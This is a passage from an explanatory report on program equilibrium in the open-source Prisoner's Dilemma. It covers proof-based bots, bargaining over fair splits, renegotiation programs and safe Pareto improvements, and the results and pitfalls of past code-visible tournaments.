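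This is why PrudentBot checks how its opponent treats DefectBot. The test distinguishes DupocBot from CooperateBot, but it only roughly approximates checking what the opponent would do if PrudentBot defected. For example, a program might defect against DefectBot's exact text and cooperate with every other program. PrudentBot cooperates with it and gets 3, when it could safely have defected and got 4.

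### Proving that a search fails

To cooperate with DupocBot, PrudentBot has to prove that DupocBot's search against DefectBot fails. The proof requires PA+1, which is Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Peano arithmetic cannot prove that assumption itself, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

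This makes PrudentBot harder to reason about than DupocBot. Peano arithmetic (PA) easily proves that DupocBot cooperates with CooperateBot. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because a search in PA+1 fails, and proving that the search fails takes PA+2, which adds the assumption that PA+1 is consistent. Filan points out that designers would need to coordinate on proof systems, because it is hard for others to prove things about a program that uses too strong a system.

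With a fixed limit of k symbols on every proof, a stronger system no longer solves the problem, and Duclaux and colleagues note that only a larger limit would. Whether the proof fits within k symbols is the open problem mentioned earlier, and it depends on the length of consistency proofs. DupocBot's search against DefectBot can fail only if the system has no contradiction shorter than about k symbols, because a few more lines would turn such a contradiction into a "proof" that DefectBot cooperates. So if PrudentBot could prove within k symbols that the search fails, the system could prove in about k symbols that it has no contradiction of about that length. Duclaux and colleagues show that the two lengths differ from k only by small terms that grow like log k and its square. Nobody knows whether a consistency proof this short exists.

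If the proofs don't fit, PrudentBot loses DupocBot and CIMCIC as partners and gets 1 from each instead of 3. Let v be the share of the field that cooperates with DupocBot but is lost to PrudentBot for this reason. The threshold becomes

q > 2(u + v).

If 20% of the opponents were DupocBots and none were punishers, PrudentBot would do better than DupocBot only if more than 40% were CooperateBots, so the extra point from CooperateBot would rarely make up for the lost partners.

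### A cheaper test

Oesterheld mentions a simpler option in the interview, which is to defect against any program that never looks at its opponent's code. He describes it as a trick and finds it unsatisfying. For a designer with a fixed proof limit, though, it has a large advantage. It can go in front of DupocBot's usual search:

```
CheckedDupocBot(opponent):
    if opponent's code never uses its input: return D
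    search for a proof that opponent(CheckedDupocBot) = C
    if the search finds one: return C
    else: return D
```

Defecting against an opponent that ignores what it reads cannot change the opponent's action and always gains a point. The check is also easy for other programs to analyze. DupocBot can quickly establish that its own code passes the check, so the added line doesn't prevent the two programs from cooperating.

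DefectBot ignores its input too, so CheckedDupocBot defects against it on the first line. PrudentBot can prove this in a few steps, without having to prove that any search fails. CheckedDupocBot and PrudentBot should therefore be able to cooperate, even if a plain DupocBot and PrudentBot can't, provided that CheckedDupocBot and PrudentBot both have search limits long enough for Löb's theorem to apply.

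The check removes v from the threshold but not u, because GuardianBot punishes CheckedDupocBot just as it punishes PrudentBot. The check also misses any CooperateBot that reads its input unnecessarily, such as one that measures the length of the opponent's code and then cooperates regardless, so for CheckedDupocBot, q should count only the CooperateBots that the check recognises.

### Why no program is best

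GuardianBot cooperates with DupocBot and defects against PrudentBot. An opposite program could cooperate only with partners that provably defect against CooperateBot, though it would need PA+2 to prove that PrudentBot does. So no treatment of CooperateBot is right against every opponent.

This is an example of the earlier result that no program does best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues compare it to older impossibility results by Luca Anderlini and David Canning for players modelled as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

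Restricting the field to programs that respond only to provable behaviour does not help, as the example of TrollBot showed. Barasz and colleagues give another example from this field, WaitFairBot, which shows that caution can leave even DupocBot worse off.

WaitFairBot comes in versions numbered by K. Each version cooperates if a certain statement about consistency is true and PA+K proves that its opponent cooperates with it. The consistency statement is true, but PA+K is too weak to prove it, so an opponent that must prove WaitFairBot's cooperation before cooperating needs a stronger system. Any program in the restricted field that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. CooperateBot reaches it at every K because it cooperates without needing a proof.

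The table shows what four programs get, ordered by how strict their conditions for cooperating are, from no conditions to conditions that no program can meet. It assumes long searches, a large K and a PrudentBot whose proofs fit within its search limit.

| | DefectBot | WaitFairBot | CooperateBot | GuardianBot | DupocBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **DupocBot** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
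| **PrudentBot** | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

DupocBot requires a proof before it cooperates, which gains it a point against DefectBot but loses it two against WaitFairBot. PrudentBot's extra test gains it a point against CooperateBot but loses it two against GuardianBot. DefectBot gains nothing more against these programs, and DupocBot won't cooperate with it.

The effect of any new condition depends on how the opponents it excludes respond:

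- An opponent that cooperates regardless now gives 4 instead of 3, a gain of 1.
- An opponent that defects regardless now gives 1 instead of 0, also a gain of 1.
- An opponent that defects in response now gives 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2.

A condition is therefore worth adding only if it excludes more than twice as many unconditional cooperators and defectors as conditional cooperators. An unexploitable program already refuses to cooperate with defectors, so a further condition can help it only by excluding unconditional cooperators.

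## Dealing with a program that wants a different outcome

Two unexploitable programs that treat CooperateBot the same way can still fail to cooperate because their designers want different terms. For example, each designer may want to be the player who gets 3.4 in the lopsided equilibrium described earlier, where that player cooperates 60% of the time and the other always cooperates and gets 1.8.

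### A game of Chicken

Let each designer choose between two programs. InsistBot cooperates 60% of the time if its opponent always cooperates in return, and otherwise it defects. FlexBot aims at full mutual cooperation but accepts the 60% split if its opponent insists on it. The average payoffs, with player 1's first, are:

| | Player 2: FlexBot | Player 2: InsistBot |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: FlexBot** | 3, 3 | 1.8, 3.4 |
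| **Player 1: InsistBot** | 3.4, 1.8 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call a game with this order of payoffs Chicken, after two drivers who race towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. In Chicken, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one designer insists and the other gives way. Because the players' positions are identical, nothing in the game determines which of them gives way.

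There is also an equilibrium in which both designers choose at random. If the opponent insists with probability p, a designer is indifferent between the two programs when

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.4 = p × 1.8 + (1 − p) × 3,

which gives p = 1/3. Each player then averages 2.6 instead of 3. Both insist in one game out of nine, and in those games two designers who both wanted to cooperate end in mutual defection. The same calculation applies to a field of FlexBots and InsistBots, where insisting pays only if fewer than a third of the opponents insist.

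Letting programs read each other's code does not prevent these clashes and can encourage them. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two people whose programs must agree on a meeting time. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the programs choose different slots, both people get 0. Suppose each person thinks the other's program will probably demand its own favourite slot but give way to any program whose code is simply "always choose my slot". Each person's best reply is then to submit that code. If both do so, their programs choose different slots and both people get 0, because the beliefs that made each program the best choice were wrong.

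### Accepting an unfair demand some of the time

If a designer always gives way, others profit by insisting on the outcome they prefer, but a designer who never gives way gets a payoff of only 1 against everyone who insists. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) proposed a compromise in which a designer accepts an unfair bargain only if the other side also gets less than it would from the fair bargain.

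His example is a Prisoner's Dilemma of four rounds, in which full cooperation gives each player 12 and constant defection gives each 8. One player considers (12, 12) fair, and the other considers (11, 13) fair. If the first player accepted (11, 13), others would have a reason to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness. The first player can safely accept (10, 11), because the second player then gets less than the 12 he could have had.

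A program can apply this principle to a single demand by accepting it with probability a and defecting otherwise. An insister then averages

3.4a + 1 × (1 − a) = 1 + 2.4a,

which is less than 3 as long as a is below 5/6. The limit depends on the size of the demand. If the insister offers to cooperate 90% of the time, which would give him 3.1, the program can accept with a probability of up to 95%. If he offers to cooperate only a third of the time, the limit is 75%.

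The last column of the table below assumes a population of programs that accept with probability a and programs that always give way. It gives the share of programs that always give way above which insisting is worthwhile.

| Probability of accepting | Program gets from an insister | Insister gets | Insisting pays if more than this share always give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 83% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 67% |
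| 80% | 1.64 | 2.92 | 17% |
| 100% | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0% |

If FlexBot accepts 80% of the time, the game is no longer Chicken, because FlexBot does better than InsistBot against both programs. It gets 1.64 instead of 1 against InsistBot, and 3 instead of 2.92 against another FlexBot.

However, against a fixed set of insisters, a program that always gives way gets 0.16 more per game than the one that accepts 80% of the time. Refusing helps only if it changes what someone else does. Some opponents may read the code and insist only when they gain by it. They would cooperate fully with the program that accepts 80% of the time, which would get 3, but insist against the program that always gives way, which would get 1.8. The 1.2 gained from one such opponent makes up for the 0.16 lost to each of seven unconditional insisters. Oesterheld suggested much the same response in his interview with Filan, which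 was to stay somewhat cooperative towards an opponent with biased terms but punish it enough that it does not gain from the bias.

The designer can adopt this rule alone, but it works only if the insister accepts an uncertain deal. Both programs must use the same coin toss, so that the insister cooperates only when the other program has accepted. In this Prisoner's Dilemma they can avoid the shared coin by cooperating less often. If the accepting program cooperates 80% of the time and the insister 48%, the averages are again 1.64 and 2.92. An insister that cooperates only if acceptance is certain will defect, and both players get 1.

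Yudkowsky adds that the penalty must account for the other side's alternatives. If an insister loses nothing by moving on to another program after each refusal, he can keep trying until one accepts and he gets his 3.4.

### Settling for less than either side considers fair

When the opponent's designer honestly believes his terms are fair, Yudkowsky suggests that each side prepare a ranked list of acceptable outcomes. Each list starts with the outcome that side considers fair, and each later entry is worse for both players, such as (100, 100), then (98, 99), then (96, 98). The two sides settle on an outcome that appears on both lists. If the lists have no outcome in common, they fall back on the ordinary equilibrium, which here is mutual defection.

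Two lists by different authors are unlikely to contain exactly the same outcome. A commenter on the post therefore replaced the list with a function that gives, for each payoff a player might get, the most he will let the other player have. *Cooperative Oracles*, a post from 2017, turned the idea into a formal procedure. Each player specifies the set of outcomes in which he does not consider himself exploited, and the procedure picks an outcome that is Pareto efficient within the overlap of the two sets. The post proves that the sets overlap if each player always has an acceptable response and these responses vary continuously with what the other player does.

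In one of the post's examples, each player wants to cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. For every point by which a player falls short of his target, he lets the other player have 0.1 points less. With the same penalty and the standing payoffs, a designer who wants the 60% split accepts an outcome only if the other player gets at most

1.8 − 0.1 × (3.4 − his own payoff).

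A designer who considers (3, 3) fair uses the same formula with 3 in place of both 1.8 and 3.4. The table gives the row player's payoff, with and without the penalty.

| | Opponent wants 3, 3 | Opponent wants the 60% split |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants 3, 3 (penalty 0.1)** | 3 | 1.75 |
| **Wants the 60% split (penalty 0.1)** | 2.87 | 1.62 |
| **Wants 3, 3 (no penalty)** | 3 | 1.8 |
| **Wants the 60% split (no penalty)** | 3 | 1.8 |

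With the penalty, asking for more than equal terms lowers the payoff by about 0.13 against either opponent. Two programs whose designers both want the 60% split still do better than two InsistBots, because each cooperates 31% of the time instead of never.

Stuart Armstrong proposed the version without a penalty in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. Each player gets what the other considers fair for him. This wastes less, but a player's own demand no longer affects his payoff, so he has no reason to moderate it. Yudkowsky objected that just one program that gives in to larger demands would then lead everyone else to demand more. In the table, all players' payoffs would drop from 3 to 1.8. With even a very small penalty, players are no longer indifferent to how much they demand.

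Both sides have to adopt the procedure and state their terms in a form the other can read. Each also has to check that the other will carry out its part, since a program could declare generous terms and then defect. A stubborn program lists only one outcome. The fair-minded program does not accept it, so both get 1, whereas random acceptance would have given the fair-minded program 1.64. CooperateBot accepts any outcome in which it cooperates, so the procedure does not determine how often the other player should cooperate, a problem that *Cooperative Oracles* acknowledges.

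### Learned policies with different ideas of fairness

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of clash experimentally in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They call it normative disagreement, which arises when developers separately train AI systems on different principles for choosing among outcomes that benefit everyone. In one of their games, the players get nothing unless they agree on payoffs of either (4, 1) or (2, 2). A system that maximises the total payoff chooses (4, 1), and one that maximises the smaller payoff chooses (2, 2).

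In one study, pairs of policies were trained by reinforcement learning, and each policy was then matched with a partner from a different training run. These new partners usually cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in another game with one obvious way to cooperate. In two bargaining games, new partners that followed the same principle did somewhat worse than policies trained together, and those that followed different principles did much worse.

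One of the bargaining games takes place on a grid, where the players can collect some coins only together. Those coins benefit one player more, but the other can make the payoffs more equal by sometimes collecting a coin alone. Some policies in the table maximise only the total payoff, others also penalise inequality, and others can switch between these two principles. A score of 1 means the best possible result by at least one of the principles, and 0 means that cooperation failed completely.

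| | Partner: total | Partner: equality | Partner: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Equality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Policies with different principles clashed badly in only one of the two seatings, scoring 0.12 there and 0.92 when they swapped seats. The switching policy adopts another of its principles when its partner seems to be following a different one, and punishes only behaviour that none of its principles explains. In the seating with the clash, letting just one policy switch was enough to raise the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which policy it was.

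But flexibility made the policies exploitable, because a policy that accepts either principle ends up following the one that its inflexible partner prefers. Stastny and colleagues argue that this trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose A uses the program from his favourite equilibrium and B uses the program from B's favourite. If A got more from this pairing than he gets in B's favourite equilibrium, he could gain in that equilibrium by switching to his program from this pairing, so it would not be an equilibrium. The same applies to B. With the 60% splits, neither player can therefore get more than 1.8, which is also what two demanders get under Armstrong's proposal.

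The policies were lookup tables and small neural networks, so the scores don't show how current AI systems would perform. DiGiovanni and colleagues later used the idea of accepting a set of terms instead of a single one. One of them, Jesse Clifton, had also worked on the 2021 study.

### Renegotiating after a clash

Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements in 2022 for games that people play through delegates. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the instructions both people give their delegates. It never leaves either person worse off, however the delegates would otherwise have played, and it sometimes leaves at least one better off. For example, two countries that might go to war over a territory could tell their delegates to hold a lottery for it instead, with each side's chance of winning the lottery equal to its chance of winning the war.

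DiGiovanni and colleagues build such improvements from programs that renegotiate. Each designer puts his original program, the default, inside a larger one:

```
RenegotiationBot(opponent):
    if opponent is not a renegotiation program:
        return what my default returns against opponent
    work out the outcome of my default against opponent's default
    if both of us would replace it with the same better outcome:
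        return my part of the better outcome
    else: return my part of the default outcome
```

If both designers use InsistBot as the default and add renegotiation that replaces a clash with full cooperation, each gets 3 instead of 1. If only one designer adds renegotiation, the programs play as before.

A designer might worry that willingness to renegotiate would weaken his position. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that he loses nothing by it if he is certain that nobody punishes renegotiation. There are two cases:

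1. The programs do not agree on an improvement. RenegotiationBot then plays its default, and by assumption the opponent treats it exactly as it would treat the default alone. The payoff is unchanged.
2. The programs agree on an improvement. It is at least as good for both players as the default outcome.

The assumption rules out many of the programs in earlier sections. Suppose a designer uses a CliqueBot as the default inside RenegotiationBot, and the combined program plays an ordinary CliqueBot. The default cooperates because the opponent's text matches its own, but the ordinary CliqueBot defects because RenegotiationBot's longer text doesn't match, so the designer gets 0 instead of 3. Programs that respond only to behaviour are less of a problem.

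The designers still have to agree on which better outcome to choose. One may want to replace a clash with (3, 3) and the other with (3.4, 1.8), in which case the defaults still clash. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program name a set of acceptable improvements, which may depend on the opponent's. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Both programs need the same rule, but choosing it causes no new conflict, because designers can offset any advantage it gives by changing their sets.

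They show that each player can then secure at least his worst payoff among all efficient outcomes. In the scheduling example, this minimum is 1 for each player. Suppose the players would otherwise get 0. Player 1 can add to his set the outcomes that give player 2 exactly 1 and himself at least 1. Player 1 gains if player 2's program accepts one of them, and nothing changes otherwise. Player 2 has no reason to respond by narrowing his own set, since the added outcomes give him only his minimum. If both players extend their sets this way, the sets overlap and each player gets at least 1.

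The result requires both designers to be certain that nobody punishes these additions, and to include an outcome when including it doesn't change their expected payoff. The players must also know each other's payoffs, and their programs must be able to recognise renegotiation programs from the code.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standing payoffs, the guaranteed minimum is 0, which is less than the 1 from mutual defection. The minimum is this low because one player always defecting while the other always cooperates is an efficient outcome, since no other outcome gives the defector 4. It rises to 1.8 only if the rules exclude every split more lopsided than 60%. More rounds of renegotiation do not necessarily help. DiGiovanni and colleagues construct cases in which both players gain in every round but finish barely above the minimum, because each expects the other to make a large concession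 at the end.

The guarantee also takes the default programs as given, although designers may insist more often once a clash costs them less. In the game between FlexBot and InsistBot, suppose two insisters renegotiate to x each, while FlexBot still always gives way. The equilibrium in which both designers use the same probabilities then changes as follows:

| Each player's payoff after a clash (x) | Probability of insisting | Average payoff |
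|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 50% | 2.4 |
| 1.8 | 100% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 100% | 3 |

Modestly improving the outcome of a clash therefore leaves both players worse off on average. Renegotiation helps in this equilibrium only if it gives each player more than 2.6.

FlexBot could prevent this by refusing the demand and renegotiating to 1.8 each. It would still get the 1.8 it gets by giving way, but the insister would get 1.8 instead of 3.4. However, if FlexBot still accepted 80% of demands from insisters that do not renegotiate, those insisters would average 2.92, and their designers would have a reason to leave renegotiation out. FlexBot would then be punishing renegotiation, which the proofs assume no program does. Refusing those insisters as well would remove the incentive, but FlexBot would get only 1 from each of them instead of an average of 1.64.

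## What contests between programs with visible code have shown

The programs described so far have mostly done what their designers intended. Contests bring together programs that strangers wrote separately, often in a hurry, and many of these don't work as intended.

### The 2013 tournament

In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma tournament for readers of LessWrong. Each entrant submitted one function in the programming language Scheme, which received the opponent's source code as its only input. Every program played every other program once but did not play a copy of itself. Entrants could describe their programs to each other but could not copy code. The winner got half a bitcoin, then worth about $50.

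Two programs that both cooperated got 2 points each, and two that both defected got 1 each. If one defected and the other cooperated, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0. Each program had 10 seconds to return an action. If a program ran out of time or crashed, it got the score a cooperator would have got, and its opponent got the score for playing against a defector. Mennen chose this rule so that no program would gain from failing to finish or from making its opponent fail.

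The top three of the tournament's 21 entries scored 39, 38 and 36. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, all three ignored the opponent's code and acted at random. The winner, by Margaret Sy, defected about 80% of the time, and the other two tossed a fair coin. If all 21 programs had cooperated, each would have scored 40.

Random programs did well partly because many entries judged their opponents by running them. Here is a simple program of that kind:

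```
TwoTestBot(opponent):
    run opponent(CooperateBot)
    run opponent(DefectBot)
    if the results are C and then D: return C
    else: return D
```

The test looks for an opponent that returns cooperation for cooperation and defection for defection. A program that cooperates at random with probability r passes with probability r(1 − r), and then acts at random again in the real game. With the standing payoffs, it averages

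(1 − r) + 3r(1 − r).

This peaks at 1.33, when r = 1/3. Sy's program, with r = 0.2, would get 1.28, and DefectBot, which never passes, would get 1. Randomness is much less useful against ε-grounded FairBot, which copies a single simulated action. With ε = 0.01, a program with r = 0.2 gets 1.42 against it, but one that always cooperates gets 3.

Many of the other entries were confused. One entrant submitted his program even though he had noticed that it cooperated with DefectBot and defected against a copy of itself. Another program crashed whenever it ran an opponent that ran other programs. A third checked whether its opponent cooperated with CooperateBot and, if so, took the action that the opponent would take against DefectBot, which is defection if the opponent is a sensible conditional cooperator.

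Other entries looked for particular words or patterns in the code. Before the deadline, one entrant announced that his program would defect unless the opponent's code had a certain structure that could return C. Another suggested defecting against any code that contained the letter D, which would rule out cooperation with most conditional cooperators. Oesterheld told Filan that such tests had little to do with the strategic situation. As he remembers it, the winner contained words that other programs looked for and defected anyway.

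### How much of the ranking was luck

A reader reran the tournament 100 times, and the order at the top changed:

| Program | Published score | Average of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Quinn's, which cooperated only with unconditional cooperators | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram's, which always defected | 34 | 36.15 |
| Sy's, which usually defected at random | 39 | 34.95 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT's fair coin | 36 | 32.48 |
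| rpglover64's fair coin | 38 | 32.03 |
| Three that always cooperated | 24, 26, 28 | 26.10, 26.10, 26.10 (to within 0.04) |

The three unconditional cooperators behaved identically, yet their published scores differed by up to 4 points, more than the 3 points between first and third place. Luck therefore decided who won, but it doesn't fully explain the result, since Sy's program was still third on average and the two fair-coin programs were sixth and seventh out of 21.

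The strong showing of a program that always defected is stronger evidence about the other entries than about the effects of visible code. About a fifth of the entries acted at random, several others were broken, and few could recognise a conditional cooperator. The rules also removed one of the main benefits of conditional cooperation, because no program met its own copy and entrants could not share code. The contest was also not a good test of proof-based programs because, as one reader pointed out beforehand, an entry that used Löb's theorem would have needed a built-in theorem prover able to reason about itself.

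### Wasting the opponent's time

Quinn's program cooperated with the three unconditional cooperators. Against everything else, it waited nine seconds and then defected. An opponent could run it once within the 10-second limit, but an opponent that ran it twice needed 18 seconds, so it timed out and got 0 instead of the 1 for mutual defection.

The delay gained Quinn no points directly. He reasoned that anyone who tested his program thoroughly would defect against it anyway, so he might as well lower their score. He later noticed that the delay had probably been a mistake in at least one case, because an entry that timed out against his program cooperated with selbram's, which always defected. Without the delay, he might have got 3 points from that entry instead of 1.

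Cooperating with CooperateBot may have helped Quinn more. The contest announcement included an example entry that cooperates with any program that cooperates with CooperateBot. Quinn's program passes this test and then defects against that entry, exploiting the weakness of third-party tests described earlier.

Several entrants protected their simulators with a timer that stopped the simulation and returned D if it took too long. This is safe, but it makes a simulator defect against slow cooperators, and it can make it defect against its own copy. Suppose two copies each allow eight seconds for simulation. The program in the real game starts its timer before the simulated programs start theirs, so if the chain of simulations lasts more than eight seconds, its timer runs out first and it defects.

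Another proposed defence was to delete the waiting instruction from the opponent's code before running it. Quinn had heard of this idea and, to mislead anyone who used it, added a condition that would be true only if the clock showed that his program had not waited.

Whether a program benefits from wasting its opponent's time depends on how the rules score a program that doesn't finish. If an unfinished program counts as a defector, as in this report's examples, a time-waster that defects scores no better than an ordinary DefectBot against an opponent that would have defected anyway. Under the 2013 rules, the time-waster's score was also unchanged in that case, but the opponent lost a point, which matters if only the ranking counts.

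### Prizes for rank reward the wrong behaviour

Oesterheld's article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, explains that if only the top places win a prize, entrants have a reason to lower other people's scores even when their own stays the same. They also have a reason to take risks, since a program with a 10% chance of coming first and a 90% chance of coming last may be more attractive than one that reliably finishes tenth.

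An entrant in 2013 had already pointed out that a program can rise in the ranking by cooperating less. Take four programs, A, B, C and D, and suppose that every pair either cooperates or defects mutually. With the standing payoffs, the total scores are:

| Pairs that cooperate | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B only | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| A–B, A–C, B–C, B–D, C–D | 7 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

A gets 2 more points in the second case but falls from joint first to joint third, so a designer would prefer the second case only if they cared more about a high payoff than about winning the contest.

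Oesterheld's solution is to split the entrants into two groups. Each program plays only against the other group, but the organiser ranks it only against its own group, so nobody gains by harming an opponent. However, the scores are less reliable because each program meets fewer opponents (about 20 instead of 39 in a contest with 40 entrants).

He guesses that spite matters little in simple Prisoner's Dilemma contests because programs have few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much themselves. The 2013 rules did allow one, since a program lost nothing by waiting nine seconds and could take a point from a rival by doing so.

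### Very short programs on Manifold

Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, hosted a contest for JavaScript programs of at most 240 characters (*Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*). The programs played a repeated game, with a random length of 1 to 100 rounds per match, and could also read and run each other's code. Each program played every program once, including itself, and the organiser averaged the points per round so that long matches did not count for more. In each round, both programs got 2 points if they both cooperated and 1 point if they both defected. If only one defected, it got 3 points and the other got 0.

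Of the 62 submissions, 20 (32%) never reached the final tournament. The organiser excluded eight at the start, mostly because they changed variables outside their own code, and removed another twelve when they produced errors or invalid results. The share is close to Oesterheld's guess that about 30% of contest entries fundamentally don't work, although not all of these exclusions were due to programming mistakes. Some programs failed only in particular pairings. One returned an invalid number only against one specific opponent, and the organiser disqualified another "for daring to simulate bot 42", which stayed in the contest and finished with 66 points.

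The scores of the 42 remaining programs ranged from 42 to 85:

| Program | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Winner, by a user called Multicore | 85.5 | 1 |
| Benjamin Cosman's program | 80.0 | 2 |
| Daniel Filan's program | 76.7 | 3 |
| Tit for tat | 66.2 | 10 |
| DefectBot | 57.0 | 26 |
| CooperateBot | 42.3 | 42 |

If all 42 had cooperated throughout, each would have scored 84, and only the winner did better than that.

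The winner simulated what the opponent would do in the current round, and what it would do in the next two if the winner defected twice. If the predicted moves were cooperate, defect and defect, the opponent was evidently cooperative but would retaliate, so the winner played tit for tat. Otherwise it defected. It could therefore exploit unconditional cooperators while keeping the cooperation of conditional ones, and it didn't have to defect in the real game to tell them apart.

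Multicore's strategy worked only because its opponents failed to notice that it was simulating them. The contest supplied a function for running other programs, and some entries checked whether that function was running them. Multicore avoided these checks by running opponents with a copy of the organiser's code for setting up a program.

### Supporting entries and bets

Each person could enter three programs on Manifold, and some used them to support a favourite program. A supporting entry cooperates with the favourite and defects against all others. If the favourite defects against its supporter, it gets 3 points from that match instead of the 1 point for mutual defection.

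Four supporting entries helped the winner, although Multicore says he arranged none of them. A user called roma submitted three because he thought choosing a good program, supporting it and betting on it was a better way to make money than writing one. At 2 points each, four such entries could add 8 points, which is more than the 5.4-point gap between first and second place. Multicore analysed 100 reruns and found that the order of the top five stayed the same after he subtracted these points.

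Filan's program had no other programs supporting it. In his interview with Oesterheld, he says he realised only afterwards that he should have submitted two programs to support a third and bet on the third. The 2013 tournament had prevented this by allowing only one entry per person.

The winning author also profited from betting on the contest. The organiser told him the result and briefly reopened the market so that he could bet on it. Multicore estimates that these late bets earned about 2,500 of his nearly 4,000 units of profit.

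Manifold hosted a second contest, with three rounds of submissions. The organiser published all programs after each round, and new programs had to play all the earlier ones as well. This makes it harder to succeed with a program that only beats the latest entries.

### Testing ε-grounded FairBot, and programs written by language models

Oesterheld also described a test of his own program in *Testing ε-GroundedFairBot in a Transparent Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament* (2018). His later note on compatibility cites it for a Scheme version of ε-grounded FairBot that reproduces its own source code. A program needs to do this under rules like those of 2013 because it receives only the opponent's text but must give its own text to the program it simulates.

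More recently, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write Python programs that read their opponents' code, and studied the programs in pairs and in evolving populations. A program that does well in a pair has adapted to one opponent, so its score is weak evidence of how it would do against new opponents.

Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen* gives more direct evidence for testing against many opponents, though from a different game. In Core War, programs written in a simple assembly language compete for control of a virtual computer. A language model evolved new programs over many rounds, and each round added one more opponent to the simulation. The programs became more robust over time. Core War has no equivalent of mutual cooperation, so this doesn't show that programs evolved in the same way would cooperate with unfamiliar programs.

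Some organisers have replaced code with ordinary language. Oesterheld ran a small Prisoner's Dilemma contest with visible prompts, and entrants in *The Open Strategy Dictator Game* submit a few paragraphs describing how their agent behaves. These strategies are easier to write and read than code, but anyone testing them has to treat the language model that interprets them as part of the program.

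### Testing a program against a fixed field

A designer can avoid most of these problems by testing a program before submitting it. The contest organisers published many of the entries, so the designer can test against programs that other people wrote, including bad ones.

**It helps to record the four outcomes separately.** Suppose the field has three CooperateBots, two DefectBots, two CliqueBots with the same text, two DupocBots and one GuardianBot. GuardianBot, described in an earlier section, punishes programs that exploit CooperateBot. The table shows how many matches end in each outcome, assuming proof searches are long enough.

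| Program tested | Mutual cooperation | Exploits opponent | Is exploited | Mutual defection | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2.3 |
| DupocBot | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2.2 |
| DefectBot | 0 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 1.9 |
| CooperateBot | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.8 |

DefectBot and CooperateBot have almost the same average, but DefectBot lacks a way to find partners, while CooperateBot lacks protection against defectors. A designer could not tell from the average alone which problem to fix.

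PrudentBot leads DupocBot by 23 points to 22, but its lead depends on a single naive opponent. If one of the CooperateBots is removed, both programs score 19. If the GuardianBot is removed instead, PrudentBot's lead grows to 22 against 19. This test is therefore not a good basis for choosing between the two programs when the designer isn't sure how many CooperateBots there will be.

Contests should be run repeatedly if any program uses randomness. The published scores of the three identical cooperators in 2013 had a standard deviation of 2 points. If two programs' totals vary by that much from run to run, independently of each other, the difference between their averages over n runs has a standard error of √(8/n). Reducing this to 0.25 points, enough to detect a half-point difference with reasonable confidence, takes 128 runs. The two fair coins in 2013 still differed by 0.45 points after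 100 runs.

The designer should test the program in a field with many naive programs, one with many defectors and one with mostly careful conditional cooperators, because removing single programs does not show what happens when an entire type of opponent becomes common. The designer should also hold back some opponents until the program is finished. Duclaux and colleagues likewise checked whether their results depended on which programs were in their library. DupocBot was the only one of the original eight programs that both players used in every fully cooperative equilibrium, but that result may not hold for a different set of programs.

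A tester should run the program against an exact copy of itself, then against near-copies with different spacing, renamed variables, another search limit or another value of ε. If the program cooperates with its exact copy but not with a reformatted one, it depends on exact matching somewhere. If it fails to cooperate only when the search limit or ε differs, that suggests the designer has made that setting too strict.

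A useful set of time-wasting test opponents includes a DefectBot and a CooperateBot that each take 90% of the allowed time, and a program that finishes quickly in the real game but never finishes when another program runs it. The tester should record both which action the tested program returns and whether it returns one in time. If it times out against the slow DefectBot, other entrants can attack it in the same way. If it defects against the slow CooperateBot, its timer is losing it partners, and the designer can compare that loss with the downside of allowing more time.

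## What repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments teach and do not teach

The best-known advice on writing Prisoner's Dilemma programs comes from contests in which pairs of programs play many rounds and each program sees only its opponent's past moves. These contests began in 1979 and have compared far more programs than the contests with visible code. Some of the advice applies to a single round with visible code, but some of it only makes sense if another round will follow.

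### Axelrod's two tournaments

In 1979, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts on the Prisoner's Dilemma to submit programs for a repeated game, and 14 entered. Each program played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Mutual cooperation gave each player 3 points per round and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector got 5 and the cooperator 0. Tit for tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, was the simplest entry and won on total points, with an average of 504 per match. Constant mutual cooperation would have given 600.

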